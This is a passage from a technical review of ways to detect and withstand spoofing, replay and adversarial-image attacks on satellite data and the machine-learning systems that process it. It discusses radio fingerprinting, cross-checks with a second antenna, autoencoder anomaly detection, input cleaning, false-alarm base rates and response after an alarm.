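| Dense city, no clear view | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The generator helped considerably in open country but hardly at all in the city, where reflections changed the signal unpredictably. SatIQ was already weak against plain replays in these tests, which compared messages in pairs. On another set of replays, its error rate fell from 18.8% with one stored example to 7.7% with 16, so operators would do better to compare each message with several examples.

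Smailes and colleagues then used the discriminator as a detector. It can protect a single satellite, because it learns to separate one genuine transmitter from replays. Its equal error rate was about 0.4%, even after the team swapped the radios for others of the same type. The rate rose to 15.9% with 16 examples, about twice SatIQ's, on replays from a type of radio not seen in training. At that setting, it would reject about one genuine message in six.

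The 0.4% figure may also be too favourable. All the replays in that test passed through the same imitation of the air path, so the detector could have learned to recognise the test equipment as well as the radios. The test used only plain replays, so the result does not cover adaptive attacks on the detector. The team recommends training on several types of radio before anyone relies on the method.

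### Is the data physically plausible?

Range checks reject values that a sensor or scene should not produce. They work well against crude errors, but a competent forgery normally stays within the range. In *Detection of Aerial Spoofing Attacks to LEO Satellite Systems via Deep Learning* (LEO is low Earth orbit), Wigchert, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2024) sent false Iridium messages from a drone to their own receiver. When they measured the signal-to-noise ratio over 250 samples at a time, only 7.7% of the false readings fell outside the range of the genuine ones, so a range check would have accepted the rest.

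Spectral checks compare readings from different wavelength bands. A fire at 1,000 kelvin that fills a thousandth of a pixel, on ground at 300 kelvin, makes the pixel about 5.5 times as bright at 4 micrometres but less than 3% brighter at 11 micrometres. Software could therefore reject a false fire that brightens both bands equally, but it would not catch readings copied from a real fire.

The attack in Firefly hid fires by evening out the readings. Real ground varies, so a check for unnatural smoothness might have caught it, though a more careful attacker could copy in readings from nearby ground without fires. A format check can also make matters worse. Two programs in the fire software expected packets of fixed lengths, and a single packet of any other length stopped the whole process. A safer program would discard the bad packet, record the event and continue.

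Another check is to compare the shadows in an image with the sun's position on its claimed date. A 20-metre building casts a shadow of about 12 metres when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and about 35 metres at 30 degrees. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the difference is more than 75 pixels, so an old winter picture with a false summer date would stand out. At 10 metres per pixel, it is only about two pixels. An attacker could also evade the check by choosing an archive picture from the same day of an earlier year, when the sun was in almost the same position.

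Plausibility checks offer little protection against faint perturbations, since a change of one brightness step rarely pushes a value out of range. Hyperspectral perturbations may be an exception, because they can produce spectra that match no real surface. The painted square designed to fool a cloud detector would be harder to reject, because its designers restricted it to mixtures of real paints.

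### Does another source agree?

A second receiver at the same ground station can reveal whether a signal came from the satellite or a nearby transmitter. A satellite dish strongly amplifies signals from the direction it points in and weakens most others, so an attacker on the ground must transmit with enough power to get in through the side or back of the dish. In *SideDish*, Salkield, Ploix and colleagues place a small antenna beside the dish that receives from nearly all directions. This antenna can pick up a strong false signal from nearby, but the satellite's signal is normally too faint for it to detect.

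Unusually, the system reports spoofing if both receivers decode the same data at the same time. If the small antenna decodes different data, the system accepts the dish's data but warns the operator that another transmitter is active.

The team measured the antennas in a chamber that absorbs radio waves and used software to simulate how a receiver would decode competing signals. They then calculated the share of directions from which one attacker could override the dish without being decoded by the small antenna:

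| Arrangement of the small antenna | Satellite silent | Satellite transmitting |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, unaffected by the dish | 4.73% | 0.16% |
| One antenna covering the back of the dish | 27.9% | 1.1% |
| Two antennas covering back and front | 6.45% | 0.34% |

The paper's headline claim, that the method rules out 70% to 99.84% of attacker positions, comes from calculations like these rather than from a detection rate in live attacks. The calculation gives every measured direction equal weight, but real attackers are mostly on the ground and would look for a direction that works. The method also misses a drone hovering in the dish's main beam, and two coordinated transmitters that deceive the dish and jam the small antenna.

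The live test instead examined whether an attacker could make genuine data look false by receiving and repeating it. The team recorded 13,110 frames that both receivers decoded in an urban area. The arrival times typically differed by only 0.042 microseconds, the time light takes to travel about 13 metres. The team calculates that even an attacker who repeats the signal with no delay must be within 48 metres of its path to have a 50% chance of success. This is good evidence that an attacker could not easily trigger false alarms, but the test did not measure how many false transmissions the system catches.

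Comparing the data received at distant ground stations would force an attacker to spoof the signal at each one. Salkield and colleagues point out in Firefly that this would need little engineering for Terra and Aqua, whose data already reaches 168 alternative stations. With two stations, a mismatch reveals a problem but not which copy is false. A third station would usually identify the false copy. The comparison will not detect changes to the scene itself or to the data on the satellite, because every station will receive the same altered data.

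Comparing pictures of the same place from different dates can expose a false scene or a perturbation that works in only one picture. In Czaja's simulations, a square designed on a single view seldom produced the chosen wrong label on other dates. The comparison works better for runways and buildings than for ships. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 18 kilometres in half an hour, so its absence from the next picture is weak evidence of tampering.

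Comparing data from different sensors can expose an attack that works on only one of them. A painted pattern has little effect on a radar echo, and a 30-centimetre metal reflector barely shows in a 10-metre optical pixel. The Firefly team recommends combining readings from several sources but did not measure the benefit. Clouds, different resolutions and the time between passes would also make sensors disagree when there is no attack, and a decoy with the right shape and metal parts could fool both radar and optical sensors.

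### Is the input or the network's behaviour unusual?

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a small set of numbers and rebuilds the input from them. If developers train it only on genuine data, it should rebuild genuine data well and unfamiliar data badly. A large reconstruction error can then trigger an alarm, and the developers need no examples of attacks to train it.

Wigchert and colleagues applied this to radio signals. They plotted 1,000 samples of the signal at a time as a grey picture, in which patterns of noise and fading become visible, and the autoencoder compressed each picture to 16 numbers. The threshold was

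average error in training + 3 × standard deviation.

The receiver stood in a Dutch field while the drone flew at up to 120 metres. The dataset contains more than 10,000 genuine messages and almost 14,000 false ones, all of which the ordinary receiver software accepted. The team reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random false picture has a larger error than a random genuine one. The average AUC was always above 0.8 when the drone hovered, above 0.75 when it circled, and above 0.99 when the receiver moved as well. Detection generally weakened as the drone climbed, which is a concern because higher transmitters resemble satellites more closely.

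A system with an AUC of 0.8 can catch far fewer than 80% of attacks. If the errors for genuine and false pictures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.8 puts their centres about 1.2 standard deviations apart. A threshold three standard deviations above the genuine average would then catch only about 3.5% of the false pictures, while flagging 0.13% of the genuine ones. Averaging the errors of 25 pictures in a row would raise the detection rate to over 99% if the errors were independent, but they probably are not, since consecutive signals travel along nearly the same path. The real curves may have other shapes, so an operator would need the measured detection rate at the chosen threshold.

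An autoencoder for satellite images would detect some attacks more easily than others. Suppose its average squared error on genuine images is 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 1/255 in every pixel adds at most about 0.000015, or 1.5% of that error, if the autoencoder removes it completely. A 16 by 16 pixel patch in a 256 by 256 image could add 0.00098, nearly doubling the error, if each pixel in the patch changes by half the brightness range. The autoencoder would probably detect the patch but miss the faint perturbation, because the error normally varies by more than 1.5% between genuine images.

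Operators can also monitor the network's internal activity, as the City St George's detector does, or the surrounding computers. *AI-based Security Monitoring for Space* (Roberts, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes an ESA project that looks for attacks in a mission control centre's data. The early tests used logs and simulated attacks, including password guessing, jamming and manipulated commands.

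One method sorted log messages into groups and looked for unusual sequences of groups. The team judged it impractical because it raised so many alarms on data without attacks. A simpler method converted each message to a list of numbers and measured its distance to the most similar message in normal data. With a suitable threshold, it caught some of the simulated attacks and raised few false alarms, although its scores jumped at the start of each ground-station pass. The team gives no detection rates. Engineers can prevent repeated false alarms by adding harmless messages to the normal data, but unless they check each message carefully, an attacker could poison that data, as in the attack on SatIQ.

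On very small satellites, monitoring uses limited power and computing that the mission also needs. Fayyaz and colleagues add that a satellite's normal behaviour changes during its life, so a model trained before launch becomes less accurate. They report on one monitor for messages between onboard components that reached F1 scores of 99.59% for flooding attacks and 87.66% for replayed messages. Its developers trained it on drone data, so those scores may not hold on a satellite.

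### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning tries to remove a perturbation before the network receives the image, for example by smoothing, compressing or rebuilding the image. Suppose neighbouring weights in the 13-band linear ship detector have random signs, and the program first replaces each two-by-two block of pixels with its average. An attack that raises some pixels and lowers others then cancels much of its own effect, but an attacker who knows about the averaging can change all four pixels in a block together. The scores after an attack are listed below, assuming that averaging leaves the unaltered image's score at 2.0. A score below zero means "no ship".

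| Perturbation budget | No cleaning | Cleaning, attacker unaware | Cleaning, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | −1.34 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| 2/255 | −4.68 | 0.33 | −0.51 |

Cleaning defeats the unaware attacker at both budgets, but the informed attacker succeeds at the larger one. An operator can also run the network on both the original and cleaned pictures and raise an alarm if the answers differ. This would catch the unaware attacker but miss the informed one, because averaging does not alter a block whose four pixels all changed by the same amount, so the network gives the same wrong answer for both pictures.

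Cleaning also removes real detail. A car that covers 90 pixels would cover about 22 after this averaging, and a network might miss it even without an attack.

In the ARMOR tests on cars filmed from a building, the average score stayed below the detection threshold despite image compression and programs that search for patches, even when the attacker did not know about these defenses. Peng's radar simulations suggested that filtering is also less effective against objects in the scene.

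### Why most alarms may be false

Attacks on satellite images are probably rare, which makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose an operator checks one million tiles, of which an attacker has altered 10. The detector catches 95% of altered tiles and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000.

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Reviewing the alarms at one minute each would take an analyst about 167 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one unaltered tile in 105,000.

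Few of the tests described here could show a false-alarm rate that low. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one tile in 100,000, a team would have to test it on about 300,000 unaltered tiles without a single false alarm. The laboratory test of the City St George's detector used only about 600 unaltered pictures per run. Even the SATversary detector's best error rate, 0.4%, would produce about 4,000 false alarms in a million tiles.

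Requiring two different checks to agree can reduce false alarms. If both have the rates in the example and their errors are independent, they would jointly flag about 9 altered tiles and 100 unaltered ones, which analysts could review in under two hours. But haze or an unusual type of roof might trigger both checks, leaving many more false alarms. Requiring agreement also makes evasion easier, because an attacker would have to avoid only one of the two checks.

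### After an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone can still investigate it. The operator should keep the raw data, the processed image, the network's output and the versions of the software and weights. The Firefly team could rerun the fire software from the beginning because NASA had archived the raw sensor data, and an investigator could do the same if the stored copy is genuine. Automatically deleting flagged data would prevent this, and would destroy valid data whenever an alarm was false.

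A satellite can send down a small part of an image instead of the whole. A window of 256 by 256 pixels with 13 bands takes up about 1.7 megabytes at two bytes per value, so a 10-minute pass at 30 megabits per second could carry about 1,300 windows. If the onboard check flags 1% of windows, that is every flagged window from about 130,000 checked, or roughly 70 Sentinel-2 tiles, but sending them would use the whole pass. Most operators would have to rank the alarms or set a stricter threshold.

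Human review works best if the analyst compares the scene with the network's answer. A person cannot see a faint perturbation but may see a ship that the network missed. The analyst should look at the image first, since a well-formed result can make a false claim seem credible. Reviewers of radar and infrared data also need training or a second source.

In ESA's monitoring project, analysts can mark each alarm as true or false, and engineers can use these labels to retrain the model. The system can also forward alarms to a security centre. Roberts and colleagues warn that an operator could lose the spacecraft if detection is slow, so some decisions must be made without waiting for a person. Fayyaz and colleagues list automatic responses on small satellites as an open research problem.

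While people investigate, the operator needs a fallback, and the right one depends on what failed. A simpler method, such as a fixed brightness rule, may still give a usable answer if the network is at fault, but it will probably fail too if the data is false, as the fixed rules for detecting fires did in Firefly. When the data is false, the operator needs data from another satellite or sensor, or has to report that no reliable answer is available. For an onboard cloud detector, the safest response is usually to take the picture anyway, although this uses some storage and transmission time. The operator should also limit how long a fallback lasts without review, because an attacker who can trigger alarms at will could use them to keep the network out of service.
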